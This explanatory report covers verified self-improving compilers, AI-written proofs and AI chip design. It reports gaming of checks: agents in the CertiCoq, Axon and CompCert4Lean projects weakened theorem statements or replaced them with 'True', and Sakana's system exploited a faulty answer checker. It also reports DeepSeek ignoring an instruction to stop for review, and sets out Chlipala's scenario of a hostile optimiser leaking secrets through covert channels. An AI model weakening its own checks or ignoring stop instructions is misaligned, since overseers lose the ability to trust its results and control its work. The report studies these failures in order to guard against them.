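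Some unproved parts remain. To start the verified machine code, the CakeML team put it inside a C program of about 30 lines and compiled that with an ordinary C compiler, which Thompson's trick could in principle affect. They also had to trust their model of the processor. Later work reduced the need for trust in such models. Kanabar (2023) based a version of CakeML's theorem on the official specification of Armv8 processors. In *Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL*, Lööw (2021) ran CakeML's compiler on a small processor with its own correctness proof.

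### When a faster compiler finds better code

The fixed-point argument requires the compiler's output to depend only on its input. This isn't true of a compiler that searches for good code until a time limit.

A compiler could spend ten minutes trying different versions of a program, check each for correctness and keep the fastest. When it compiles its own source, the new build may run faster than the old one. The new build can then try more candidates in its own ten-minute search, so it may find a still faster version of itself. The source code hasn't changed, and no one needs a new proof, because the original theorem covers anything the checker accepts. The total speedup from repeating this depends on how quickly good candidates become harder to find.

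Making a search program faster lets it try more changes only if the search is limited by time. CryptOpt, which searches for fast cryptographic code, tries a set number of changes, so a faster version would finish sooner but wouldn't try any more of them.

Chlipala challenges researchers to build a compiler that can compile itself, uses massively parallel computation to search for better code, and comes with a proof that covers more than its input-output behaviour. CakeML meets the first requirement. According to Chlipala, verified compilers have so far done only fairly limited searches and made little use of parallelism. He expects powerful systems to need both extensive search and parallelism, because engineers often can't go straight to a good design, and the practical way to search through many designs is to use many processors at once.

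Such a compiler would lose some of the predictability that makes ordinary compilers easy to check. Two builds from the same source might differ because one computer was busier than the other, or because parts of the parallel search finished in a different order. Diverse double-compiling would then produce a mismatch even though nobody had tampered with either build. The compiler could avoid this by recording the choices made during its search so that others could replay them.

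### Secrets that correct answers can leak

A specification for a searching compiler has to permit many different outputs for the same program, or there would be no alternatives to search. Chlipala warns that this freedom is dangerous if something hostile makes the choices. He uses computer security as a stand-in for AI safety, with a human attacker in the role that a hostile superintelligence might play.

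His example is a company's email server. When an employee asks for a list of his messages, the specification lets the server return them in any order, because the order they are stored in on disk is the fastest to return. But this also lets the server choose an order based on the boss's inbox. It could list the employee's messages newest first if the boss has heard from a certain lawyer, and oldest first if not, and either list would meet the specification. Ten messages can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a single list could leak 21 bits of someone else's private information.

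A compiler that serves many customers could also leak one customer's confidential source code to another. It often makes no difference to a program whether a variable goes in one register or another, so the compiler could base that choice on the confidential code. Each compiled program would still behave exactly as its source does. Fixing the order of an email server's messages prevents it from leaking information through that order. Fixing a compiler's output is harder, because the compiler must be free to produce different code in order to improve.

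Chlipala also warns about side channels, the indirect ways a system gives away information. Even if the server always returns the same list in the same order, it might take longer when the boss's inbox is in a certain state, and the employee could measure the delay.

An optimisation can make a program leak secrets through its running time. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password by comparing all eight letters before it answers, and a faster version stops at the first wrong letter. The two always give the same answer, so new(x) = old(x) for every x, and an optimiser that checked only speed and this equation would choose the faster version. But that version takes slightly longer for each correct letter at the start of a guess. An attacker who can measure this precisely can find the letters one at a time, with at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of searching through about 209 billion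 possible passwords.

A program required to take the same total time in every case can still leak information. In Chlipala's last version of the email example, the server returns the same list after the same delay, but it writes to memory at different moments depending on the boss's inbox. A spy who rents space on the same cloud computer might detect the difference.

### A menu of acceptable behaviours

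Chlipala suggests a middle way between letting the system choose freely and dictating everything it does. People write a list of deterministic behaviours, each safe, and the system picks one and keeps to it.

The difference lies in when the system chooses. Let x be the employee's request together with his own messages, and let s be everything the server must keep secret from him. The loose specification is

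for every x and every s, the output is one of the orders permitted for x.

This lets the server choose again for each request, with s in view. With a menu M, the specification becomes

there is one function f in M such that, for every x and every s, the output is f(x).

The menu might contain "sort by date" and "sort by sender". Since f does not depend on s, the menu can't reveal anything about the boss's inbox. Counting everything an observer could measure as part of the output also rules out leaks through timing.

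The idea has worked on a limited problem. Chlipala reports that one of his recent projects showed how to prove that a compiler doesn't introduce timing leaks. Each run of the compiler must choose one deterministic behaviour, and only non-secret information may influence the choice. His group used a similar approach to prove that hardware prevents secrets from leaking between servers.

If the system sees the secrets before it picks from a menu of 1,024 items, its choice can reveal 10 bits of information about them. A self-improving system would have to choose again each time it replaced itself, so "exactly once" would mean once per replacement.

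Limiting the search by time can also leak information between customers who share a computer. One customer's job can slow down another's search and change the code it finds, which reveals something about the first customer's activity. Giving each search a fixed number of candidates prevents this, but then a faster compiler can't use its speed to find better code. A better solution might be to run the compiler's search for improvements to itself on a separate machine that holds no secrets, and freeze the result before any customer uses it.

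The hardest part is writing the menu. Listing some safe ways to sort email is easy, but a menu for a self-improving compiler has to allow optimisations that nobody has invented yet while excluding any that leak. Chlipala also imagines a much more ambitious menu, of designs for future factories that all respect human rights. To prove that every design was acceptable, someone would first have to define respect for human rights in formal logic, and using a menu doesn't make that easier. He calls the idea the closest thing he has so far to a reusable principle for alignment, and presents the compiler challenge as an unsolved problem.

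## How well do AI systems write faster code, and can they prove it correct?

Recompiling a compiler with itself stops making it faster after a round or two. Further speedups need new optimisations, and keeping the guarantee of correctness means proving those optimisations correct. By late 2026, AI systems were devising optimisations and writing proofs, but rarely for the same code. The largest speedups were in programs that people had tested but not proved correct.

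### Speedups without proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each new version, and builds on the ones that score best. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported that the system found a better way to divide up the large matrix products used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the kernels run 23% faster on average than under a rule written by Google's engineers, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. In another run, AlphaEvolve started with code that the XLA compiler had already optimised and made an attention kernel, which handles a central step in a language model, 32% faster. Google took these measurements itself, against its own code. The system checked the attention kernel on random inputs, and human experts then reviewed the final version.

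KernelBench (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 250 tasks. In each, a model must write a faster GPU program to replace code that uses PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models. The benchmark compares the program's speed with PyTorch's and also checks its correctness on random inputs. When KernelBench came out in early 2025, the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Those models were several generations old by late 2026.

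In one test, Anthropic gives a model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run faster. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude's speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

I would be a little careful with the 52.

The figure is partly due to the slow starting code, which left plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and we can't tell how much faster a good engineer could make the code in a month from an estimate of how long a person needs to make it 4 times faster.

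Tests can also be wrong. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speedups from its AI CUDA Engineer, but outside programmers soon found that some of the speedups came from a flaw in the code that checked the answers. Any search that keeps the fastest program to pass a test is likely to select programs that exploit such a flaw, because skipping part of the work makes a program faster.

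### Compilers that agents wrote and proved

Several projects in 2026 asked coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, to write proofs as well as code. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code the task of proving that one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own programming language, preserves program behaviour. The pass names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then return f(y)".

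Paraskevopoulou told the agent to follow a correctness proof that human experts had spent several months writing for a closely related pass. After about 96 hours, the agent had produced 7,783 lines of Rocq, compared with 5,294 in the human version. Paraskevopoulou gave advice in plain English and repaired two commands by hand near the end. Having a proof to follow seems to have mattered a great deal. When the agent was first asked to finish an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines, it made some progress and then kept repeating itself without getting further.

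The theorem covers only programs that finish. The older proof handled programs that run forever by counting steps, which required the compiled program to run for at least as many steps as the original. That argument fails here because the optimisation removes steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps before this pass and two after it. The agent identified this problem and gave a counterexample, but couldn't repair the proof.

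*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean and Claude Code* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a whole compiler over 34 days under Rinard's supervision. The compiler, Axon, translates a small Fortran-like language into ARM assembly code. The project contains 38,188 lines of Lean, of which 30,997 are theorems and their proofs. Rinard didn't read the verified code or the proofs.

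The agent proved that Axon's basic translation is always correct, but left the optimisations unproved. Instead, each optimisation outputs its new program with a certificate, a list of claims such as "at this point, r in the new program equals t in the old one". A verified checker tests whether the claims are true and sufficient to show that the two programs behave alike. If not, Axon discards the optimisation and keeps the slower program. Axon therefore always produces a result for a well-formed program, which Leroy's theorem doesn't guarantee.

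With this design, even a faulty optimisation can be useful. An early version of one pass assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout the loop. When a loop sets x to 1 and later to 2, this is false, and the checker rejected the result. When a loop assigns x only once, the assumption holds, and the checker accepted the result. The agent also devised a new rule for choosing which variables to keep in registers, which made code up to 1.85 times as fast. It wrote and tested the rule in less than an hour, and the rule needed no new proof.

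Axon's code is still slow by ordinary standards. On 24 small numerical programs, it took on average 2.18 times as long to run as code from GNU's Fortran compiler at its second optimisation level. This is partly because Axon checks that every array access is within bounds and the Fortran versions don't. Axon also compiles slowly, taking 103 seconds on one program that the GNU compiler compiled in 0.14 seconds.

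*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) addresses a harder kind of compiler, the just-in-time (JIT) compilers that web browsers use to run JavaScript. These compilers produce machine code while the program is running and optimize it for the kinds of data the program has handled so far. If an addition has only received whole numbers, the compiler writes fast code for whole numbers, plus a check that returns to a slower interpreter if another kind of value appears. Attackers look for places where a check is missing.

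Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, guided by Ebner, took four weeks to write a small JavaScript engine in about 6,500 lines of C, along with 485,000 lines of Lean. The Lean theorem guarantees that the engine never crashes, whatever program it is given. It applies to the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the C compiler that produced it, and it also covers everything the JIT compiler could generate.

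However, the theorem does not guarantee that the engine gets the right answer. Its JIT compiler could mistake some other value for a whole number, compute a wrong result, and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem is therefore much weaker than new(x) = old(x). On x86-64 processors, the JIT-compiled code ran 2.6 to 9.3 times as fast as SafeJIT's interpreter on four tiny benchmarks. In Ebner's rough comparison with V8, the engine in Google Chrome, SafeJIT ranged from about twice as fast to about three times slower.

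Ebner sent about 180 prompts, 68 of which were variants of "Excellent work, please continue!" Some of the others mattered more. On the fifth day, Ebner noticed that the agent wasn't using separation logic, a method for reasoning about one part of a computer's memory at a time. Switching required converting about 28,000 lines of existing proofs.

### Moving CompCert to Lean

The proofs of CompCert, the verified C compiler that Leroy described in 2009, work only in Rocq. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to move the compiler's core to Lean, where AI systems had recently done well at proving mathematical theorems. One member of the team directed the agents from 11 August to 24 September. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first and on GPT-6 Astra from 17 September.

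Rocq and Lean differ in their logic and libraries, so the job required more than a change of notation. For example, CompCert's theorem covers programs that run forever, which requires infinite lists of events. Rocq users can define such a list directly, but the version of Lean used here did not allow this, so the agents represented the list as a function that takes a number n and returns the nth event. They then had to check that the proofs about programs that run forever could be rebuilt using this function.

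Wang and colleagues divided the code into 166 units so that many agents could work at once. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs blank. Other agents compared these translations with the Rocq originals. After this check, the main proving work began with a list of 4,908 proof obligations, which were statements that either still needed a proof or had one that must be preserved. An automatic process brought the number completed to 4,437. The supervisor then stopped it and opened separate sessions for the remaining 471, in which the agents still found the proofs.

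The result is the same kind of theorem as Leroy's, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The 149,038 lines of Rocq became 391,963 lines of Lean.

Of the supervisor's 1,071 messages, only three proposed a technical solution, and an agent corrected one of those. Agents initially sorted the messages, and a short message from an expert can matter a lot, so the count probably understates the human contribution. Still, the first version of CompCert took three person-years and was less than a third of the size.

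### Errors that a proof checker cannot see

When agents first reviewed the translated statements, they found 1,091 that consisted of nothing but the word "True".

In Lean, a theorem has a name, a statement and a proof. "True" is a valid statement with a trivial proof. Suppose a theorem called `allocation_correct` is meant to establish that register allocation preserves the behaviour of every program. If an agent keeps the name but replaces the statement with "True", the proof checker will correctly accept the proof, but the theorem will no longer be about register allocation.

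Such an error may show up later, when another proof needs the missing fact. But most of the proofs were still blank, so little depended on the empty statements. The review also found that the project's main file didn't include any of the translated modules, so a build that seemed to check the whole project had checked almost nothing.

Errors that make a statement too strong are easier to notice, because the proofs fail and somebody eventually looks at the statement. One statement about floating-point numbers was false because it was missing two assumptions. The agents couldn't prove it, and eventually found a counterexample. In another case, proofs failed because a faulty definition turned the number 1.0 into something that became 0 when converted to an integer. When a statement is too weak, it is easier to prove than the right one, so the work appears to be going well.

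This is a problem if the agent writing the proof can also edit the statement. In the CertiCoq project, the agent got stuck on programs that never finish. At one point it dropped the requirement about the number of steps and filled in zero, which made that part of the statement trivial. Paraskevopoulou caught this only during the proof of the final theorem. Rinard saw similar behaviour. When a proof was hard, the agent sometimes weakened the conclusion, added an assumption, or left a gap and explained why it was acceptable.

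The obvious remedy is to lock the statements before attempting the proofs and reject any proof that changes them, as Wang and colleagues did after the review. The same rule applies to untrusted optimisers.

Even after the statements are fixed, a proof can miss bugs if its model of the machine is wrong. SafeJIT had two such bugs. A processor keeps copies of recent instructions, so a JIT compiler that writes new code on a RISC-V chip must ask the operating system to clear the old copies. SafeJIT made the request but would have carried on even if it had failed. The proof missed this because the first model of the processor left out the copies. SafeJIT also stores memory addresses in 48 bits, which was safe in the model, but some real systems can assign larger addresses.

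An agent had written both the engine and the model, and made the same optimistic assumptions in each. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems within minutes. Once the model was corrected, the proofs failed at the code that needed to change. So the proofs helped find the bugs, but only after someone had questioned the model.

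Axon's theorem has a smaller mismatch with the hardware. ARM processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction, rounding once at the end. Axon's model rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, so its results can differ slightly from the chip's.

Nobody has proved that the Lean definitions in CompCert4Lean match the Rocq ones, so our trust in its statements depends on the reviews. Reviewing and repairing the statements accounted for about 59% of the text the agents processed. At the worst point, 104 of the 166 units had at least one critical finding. That number fell to one in the last broad review of the definitions, and a further check cleared it. But in the final review of the proof obligations, 25 units had no accepted result, and the supervisor waived the last planned checks.

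The tests are reassuring about the compiler itself. On 18,807 programs, the old and new compilers produced identical intermediate code at all nine stages compared. Wang and colleagues also planted errors in several passes, and the comparison caught every one at the right stage. The comparison can't check the definition of C in the same way. The theorem doesn't cover programs with undefined behaviour, so if the definition wrongly treated more programs as undefined, the theorem would cover fewer programs and the test results would stay the same.

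### Twenty-four hours of optimisation

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an agent could make the compiler produce faster programs while still proving the theorem. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active working time on the Lean version and the same on the Rocq version. They repeated this with two models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1. The table gives the reduction in the compiled programs' running time, relative to the original CompCert 3.17. The team used ten inputs for six programs from SPEC, a standard industry benchmark.

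| Model | 29 small programs, Rocq | 29 small programs, Lean | SPEC, Rocq | SPEC, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Astra's Lean version has three new passes, each covered by a proof, including path splitting and loop unrolling. To see how path splitting works, suppose a program sets x to 1 or 2, depending on some condition, and then computes x × 8. The compiler can't work out the product in advance because x could have either value. Path splitting makes two copies of the code that follows, one where x is always 1 and the product is 8, and one where x is always 2 and the product is 16. Loop unrolling repeats the body of a loop several times in a row.

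Both passes copy code, and Astra wrote one proof for both. The proof shows that each copied instruction does the same thing as the original, so the program behaves the same way whichever copies it runs. The rule for choosing what to copy can therefore change without a new proof.

The third pass swaps neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other, to make better use of the registers. This complicates the usual step-by-step proof. If the old program computes a and then d, and the new one computes d and then a, the two don't match after one step. The proof has to describe this halfway state and show that they match again after the second step. Another problem arises if another part of the program jumps straight to the second instruction, so Astra's pass leaves that entry point unchanged and puts the swapped pair in a separate block.

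Both the Lean and the Rocq versions kept the theorem and its assumptions. The size of the gains is less certain. The percentages are relative to the original CompCert, but the Lean compiler was already producing slightly faster code than CompCert when the campaign began. Over all 39 tests in Astra's campaign, the compiled programs took 1.8% less time than CompCert's at the start and 10.5% less at the end, so Astra itself cut the time by about 9%. Code from the same starting compiler was 3.2% faster than CompCert's in DeepSeek's measurements and 0.4% slower in Kimi's, so differences of two or three points between separate sets of measurements mean little.

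The agents also tuned the compiler on the programs used to score it. Wang and colleagues found no code in Astra's or DeepSeek's versions that detected a particular benchmark. But some of the new rules were narrow, and nobody has shown that these rules help with other programs.

It is unclear why the results were better in Lean. Astra completed full builds of 106 versions in Lean and 40 in Rocq while processing roughly the same amount of text, so it had more chances to find something good in Lean. Astra could be better at Lean, or the way the two projects are organised could explain the difference. It may also be luck, since each model had only one campaign in each language. DeepSeek's runs are even weaker evidence, because it came across records of earlier optimisation work and carried on despite an instruction to stop for review.

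### Do AI systems write better compilers than people?

Other C compilers produce faster code than CompCert, so improving on it is a fairly modest achievement. GCC is a better comparison. The next table gives running times for programs compiled by Astra's Lean version and by GCC 15.2.0, with the original CompCert set to 1.

| Program | Astra's Lean version | GCC |
|---|---|---|
| 29 small programs (average) | 0.883 | 0.796 |
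| Particle transport | 0.964 | 0.457 |
| Fluid simulation | 0.967 | 0.651 |
| Heat conduction | 0.893 | 0.629 |
| Molecular modelling | 0.898 | 0.656 |
| Zstd (compression) | 0.831 | 0.722 |
| SQLite (database) | 0.905 | 0.990 |

On the small programs, CompCert's code takes about 26% longer to run than GCC's, and Astra reduced that gap to about 11%. GCC's code is also faster on every larger program except SQLite. The figures for the larger programs come from single runs, but most of the gaps are too wide for that to matter much.

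The premise that AI outperforms people holds only partly for compilers. Agents supervised by one expert for a few weeks can now build a verified compiler far more quickly than people used to, but they had a lot of help from earlier human work. In CompCert4Lean, the agents had CompCert to copy. The CertiCoq proof followed an existing one, and Rinard thinks earlier verified compilers were almost certainly in Claude's training data. The passes that Astra added are well-known techniques. None of these projects produced a compiler that consistently beats GCC.

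AI systems look stronger on individual pieces of code. AlphaEvolve improved on rules written by Google's engineers, and Claude far exceeded what Anthropic expects from a person in a day. These results matter more for an AI system trying to speed itself up, because they concern the code that trains and runs AI models. But they rely on tests and human checking rather than proof. The verified compilers in this section produce code only for ordinary processors, so none can compile a GPU kernel.

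## Can chips be designed and proved the same way?

The compiler theorems described so far assume that the processor carries out each instruction as its documentation describes. To remove that assumption, someone has to prove that the circuit design does this. Circuits suit such proofs fairly well because the number of bits in a circuit stays fixed during a calculation. But no proof covers the physical silicon.

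### From specification to silicon

A processor's specification is its instruction set, which lists the instructions and what each one does to registers and memory. RISC-V, for example, is an open instruction set that anyone may build a processor for. An instruction set usually doesn't fix how long an instruction takes, so a slow processor and a fast one can both meet the same specification. A faster processor is therefore a function-preserving speedup, at least for programs that never read a clock.

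Designers get from the instruction set to a chip in four steps.

| Step | What designers can prove | What they simulate or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set to RTL | That the RTL carries out every instruction correctly (proof assistant), or that it has particular properties (solver) | Whether test programs give the same results on the RTL as on a reference simulator |
| RTL to gates | That the gates compute the same function (equivalence checker or verified synthesis tool) | Estimated speed and power |
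| Gates to layout | That the wires connect the gates as intended (layout checker) | Signal delays, based on the manufacturer's measurements of its transistors |
| Layout to silicon | Nothing about an individual chip | Whether each finished chip passes its tests |

The first step is the hardest to prove, and most teams rely heavily on simulation for it. According to 2024 Siemens figures cited in slides from Stanford's High Assurance Computer Architectures Lab, critical bugs reach the first manufactured chips in more than 85% of projects, although verification takes over half the effort. The lab expects AI-driven design to make this worse by shortening design times and adding bugs.

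Simulation misses bugs for the same reason that software tests do. In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made four faulty versions of each of 31 circuits, for a total of 124. They used formal tools to confirm that every faulty version behaved differently from its original. A simple test generator without AI caught 36 of the faulty versions with tests of 32 steps and 75 with tests of 64 steps. Tests of 128 steps caught only three more, so 46 faulty versions still passed.

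### Asking a solver for a difference

An equivalence checker compares two versions of a circuit. Suppose the original outputs 1 when a and b are both 1, or when a and c are both 1:

old = (a AND b) OR (a AND c)

This takes three gates. A synthesis tool can save one of them:

new = a AND (b OR c)

The checker feeds the same a, b and c to both circuits and connects their outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. The checker then uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, to search for an input that makes the XOR gate output 1. If a is 0, both circuits output 0. If a is 1, both output b OR c. No input makes them differ, so the change is correct.

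Suppose the tool makes a mistake and produces a AND (b XOR c). Again the circuits agree when a is 0. When a is 1, they differ only if b and c are both 1, because that is the only case where b OR c differs from b XOR c. The solver returns a = b = c = 1, and a designer can put those values into a simulator to see what went wrong.

Anyone could check this circuit by hand by trying all eight input combinations. Solvers are useful for circuits with hundreds of inputs, though some circuits, especially multipliers, remain difficult for them.

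Most circuits also have memory, made up of flip-flops that each hold one bit from one clock tick to the next. If the two designs have matching flip-flops, the checker only needs to check whether, in a single tick, the same stored bits and inputs always lead to the same outputs and new stored bits. If they do, and the two designs start in the same state, they will always give the same outputs for the same sequence of inputs. Leroy's proof about register allocation works the same way.

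This method can reject a correct speedup. Imagine a circuit that counts 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on, storing the number in a high bit h and a low bit l. The original computes the next high bit as l AND (NOT h). Since h and l are never both 1, an optimiser can use l alone and save two gates. But the solver will try h = l = 1, find that the old circuit gives 0 and the new one gives 1, and report a difference. Those bits represent the number 3, which the counter never reaches. To get the change accepted, the designer first has to prove that fact. (The next high bit is 1 only if l is 1, and the next low bit is 1 only if l is 0, so they can't both be 1.)

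More ambitious redesigns are a major source of speed, but they are harder to prove correct. A processor that works on five instructions at once has flip-flops with no counterpart in a processor that finishes each instruction before starting the next. The checker can't pair the flip-flops of the two designs, so someone has to prove instead that the new design correctly implements the instruction set.

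### Processors that people have proved correct

People had connected a verified compiler to a verified processor before AI agents could help. Lööw built Silver, a small processor, to run CakeML programs. He described its circuit in HOL4 and proved that it implements its instruction set. He translated the circuit into Verilog, a widely used language for RTL, with a tool that also proves each translation correct. One theorem can then cover a program and the hardware under it, down to the Verilog. The programs Lööw put on Silver included the CakeML compiler and a proof checker.

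The trusted base of such a system contains only the specification of the program, the definition of what Verilog means, and HOL4. It doesn't include the compiler or the instruction set, because the proofs about them connect to each other.

Simulators and synthesis tools can interpret the same Verilog differently, so a design might pass every simulation and still turn into the wrong gates, even if neither tool has a bug. Lööw wrote a definition of Verilog's meaning that supports both simulation and synthesis, and used it to build a verified synthesis tool, Lutsig. Lutsig produces gates for certain FPGAs, which are chips that users can rewire after manufacture.

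Lööw counted only three earlier projects with similar ambitions, the first begun in the late 1980s. As far as he knew, they had run only small programs on their verified hardware. He quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who predicted in 1969 that confidence in such systems would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

Silver is a proof of concept, and fast processors are much more complicated. Most execute instructions out of order. If one instruction is waiting for data from memory, the processor starts a later one whose inputs are ready, then makes the results take effect in the original order. It also predicts which way a program will branch and starts executing that path, but must undo the work if the prediction was wrong.

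Researchers have verified simpler out-of-order designs, but verifying a modern one is still very hard. *Towards Verifying Correctness and Timing Properties for Out-of-Order Machines* (Nwabueze, 2026), a master's thesis that Chlipala supervised, describes an MIT project that aims for a complete proof. By May 2026 Nwabueze had proved results about individual parts, such as a queue and a multiplier. To make the proofs easier, the group had also designed the processor to keep copies of its register values, so that it can restore them after a wrong guess, and to delay every memory access that depends on a guess. Nwabueze calls delaying these accesses "extremely pessimistic" and says it isn't meant for production.

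The multiplier proof concerns timing, which can leak a processor's secrets just as it could leak those of Chlipala's email server. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, exploit instructions that a processor has started and then undone. These instructions leave traces in the cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker can recover secrets by measuring how long later memory accesses take.

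### One person, several agents and a chip

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing a group of AI agents that went from an empty repository on 6 July 2026 to a submitted chip design on 10 August. He worked evenings and weekends, using Claude models on consumer subscriptions. He had designed network switches in the 1980s and later spent fifteen years on software for formal proof.

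For most of the five weeks, the agents worked on number theory. Hickey tried and failed to prove the twin prime conjecture, and he developed his working rules along the way. The agents then built the computer system in seven days. It includes a compiler from a small language to a simple instruction set, a program that switches between tasks, and a design with a RISC-V processor. The design also contains a switching network. Lean checked the proof that the network's routing works, and that proof relies on a theorem Hickey published in 1990. No person wrote any of the RTL, and Hickey didn't review any of the proofs.

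He sent the design to Tiny Tapeout, which lets many people share one manufacturing run by giving each a small area of the chip.

Five long-running agents handled coordination, mathematics, the compiler, the circuit and the evidence. For each piece of work, they had to supply an implementation, a specification, a proof, tests and what Hickey calls a certificate. The certificate restates the specification in simpler terms and includes a proof that the full specification implies this simpler version. A reader who looks only at the certificate therefore can't overestimate what the agents proved, though the certificate may omit some of it.

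An agent that got stuck on a proof was not allowed to weaken the statement, as agents had done in Paraskevopoulou's and Rinard's projects. A second agent had to confirm every result. During the mathematical work, the agents kept a log of mistakes whose numbering reached 256. It included outdated citations, claims that went beyond the measurements, and badly formed statements. None was an incorrect proof that had got into the record, because Lean rejects incorrect proofs.

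### What the proofs cover

Lean checked only the first link in the hardware chain, from the specification to the circuits that a verified generator produced from it. Hickey found no public tool that could translate arbitrary Verilog into Lean, so the agents used SAT-based equivalence checks for the later links. One compared the circuits that Lean had checked with the Verilog that went into the chip-making tools, and another compared that Verilog with the resulting gates. Three different agents built the checkers for the chain. The checkers disagreed twice, and the agents had to track down the differences.

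These links are much stronger than simulation, but they require trusting the solver and the software around it. Many modern solvers can output proofs for a small verified program to check, which would remove most of that extra trust. Lööw's verified synthesis tool also covers the step from Verilog to gates, but it works in HOL4 and targets FPGAs.

A bigger limitation is that little of the chip came through this chain. In the version submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (31.9%) came from circuits that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from RTL that agents had written directly. Hickey revised the design before the run closed, and it grew to 1,468 flip-flops. He hadn't repeated the measurement, so he gives no percentage for the final version. His map of it shows that the checked circuits are three units that multiply and add numbers, along with the circuits that pass data to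 them. Agents wrote the RISC-V core directly. Of the 11,212 cells of logic on the map, 1,443 (12.9%) can be traced by name to the checked circuits.

The agent-written RTL may well be correct, but a proof about a multiplier says nothing about the processor next to it.

Hickey's main claim is an economic one, that proof used to be a luxury but becomes essential with AI, because one person can't otherwise trust so much machine-made work. His records support part of this. In the last 117 hours of the campaign, he was engaged for about 37 hours, and the agents inserted almost 57,000 lines of Lean. But the records don't include the cost of a theorem. His only attempt to measure how much verification adds to the cost of development failed. He ran the measurement three times and withdrew the result the same day, because the second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. One run put the extra cost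 in the range of 10 to 100 times, which the original claim had ruled out.

He describes the project as an existence proof and doesn't claim that other people would get the same results. This is one specialist's account of his own work, but the code is public, so anyone can replay the proofs. There is no chip to test yet, and the manufacturer's estimated delivery date is 12 May 2027.

### How well do AI systems design chips?

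Within chip design, AI has been used longest for layout. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system they later named AlphaChip could place the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs, the company's own chips for running AI.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt AlphaChip's method and found that older techniques often did as well or better, including simulated annealing, a form of random search from the 1980s. Google replied that the researchers had not pre-trained AlphaChip on earlier chips, had used far less computing power, and had stopped training too soon. Google's best evidence comes from confidential designs, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues,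 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers, cites it as a case where limited transparency can keep a field from building on strong-looking results. AlphaChip's use in real TPUs shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they beat the best alternative.

Correctness is a minor concern in this dispute because moving a block changes the length of the wires but not the logic, and ordinary tools check the connections afterwards. Layout is therefore a good task for an AI system that people don't fully trust.

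AlphaEvolve, the Google system that sped up Gemini's kernels, has also changed the logic of a TPU. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct. However, according to the AlphaEvolve paper, the synthesis tools found the same saving by themselves later in the process.

In 2026 agents began to produce whole processors. The start-up Verkor gave its agent a 219-word specification, and 12 hours later the agent had produced a complete layout for a RISC-V processor called VerCore. Kundu writes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that VerCore's estimated performance is close to that of a low-end Intel chip from 2011. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, and nobody had made the chip when Kundu wrote. Verkor told the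 agent to test its design against Spike, a RISC-V simulator, in instructions quoted in *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*.

Elektroniktidningen's *En AI har designat en Riscfemma* reports that the agent sometimes reasoned about Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, although the parts of a circuit all work at once. It also optimised only when instructed to. Verkor's team estimates that a production-ready design would still need five to ten experts, according to daily.dev's *How agentic AI chip design built a full RISC-V core*.

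Agents have done better when they start from a good human design. In one experiment from *CHIA*, an open-source project for AI-driven chip design, they started with BOOM, an out-of-order RISC-V processor, and shortened its slowest signal paths enough to double the clock speed. The number of instructions completed per tick fell by about 3%, so the processor became about 1.94 times as fast overall. The team checked the new design by booting Linux on it and running more than 25 trillion instructions of a standard benchmark. This test is impressive, but it does not prove the design correct, and BOOM is the type of processor that the MIT group has found so hard to verify.

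The start-up Architect Labs claims to have combined design and proof. According to *Redwood* (2026), two people wrote a high-level specification for an AI accelerator, and an AI system then produced the RTL, the tests, formal proofs and the chip's software in under two weeks. If the proofs covered the whole accelerator, this would be the strongest example so far of an AI system building a provably correct, faster version of itself. But chip designers use "formal proof" for anything from a small property of one module to a theorem about a complete processor, so the phrase alone doesn't show how much Architect Labs has proved.

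AI agents designed a new architecture for the company's later processor, Frostbite. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that its performance per watt is 4.59 times that of a processor that executes instructions in order. The figure falls to 3.83 on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned. Both numbers come from tests done before manufacture.

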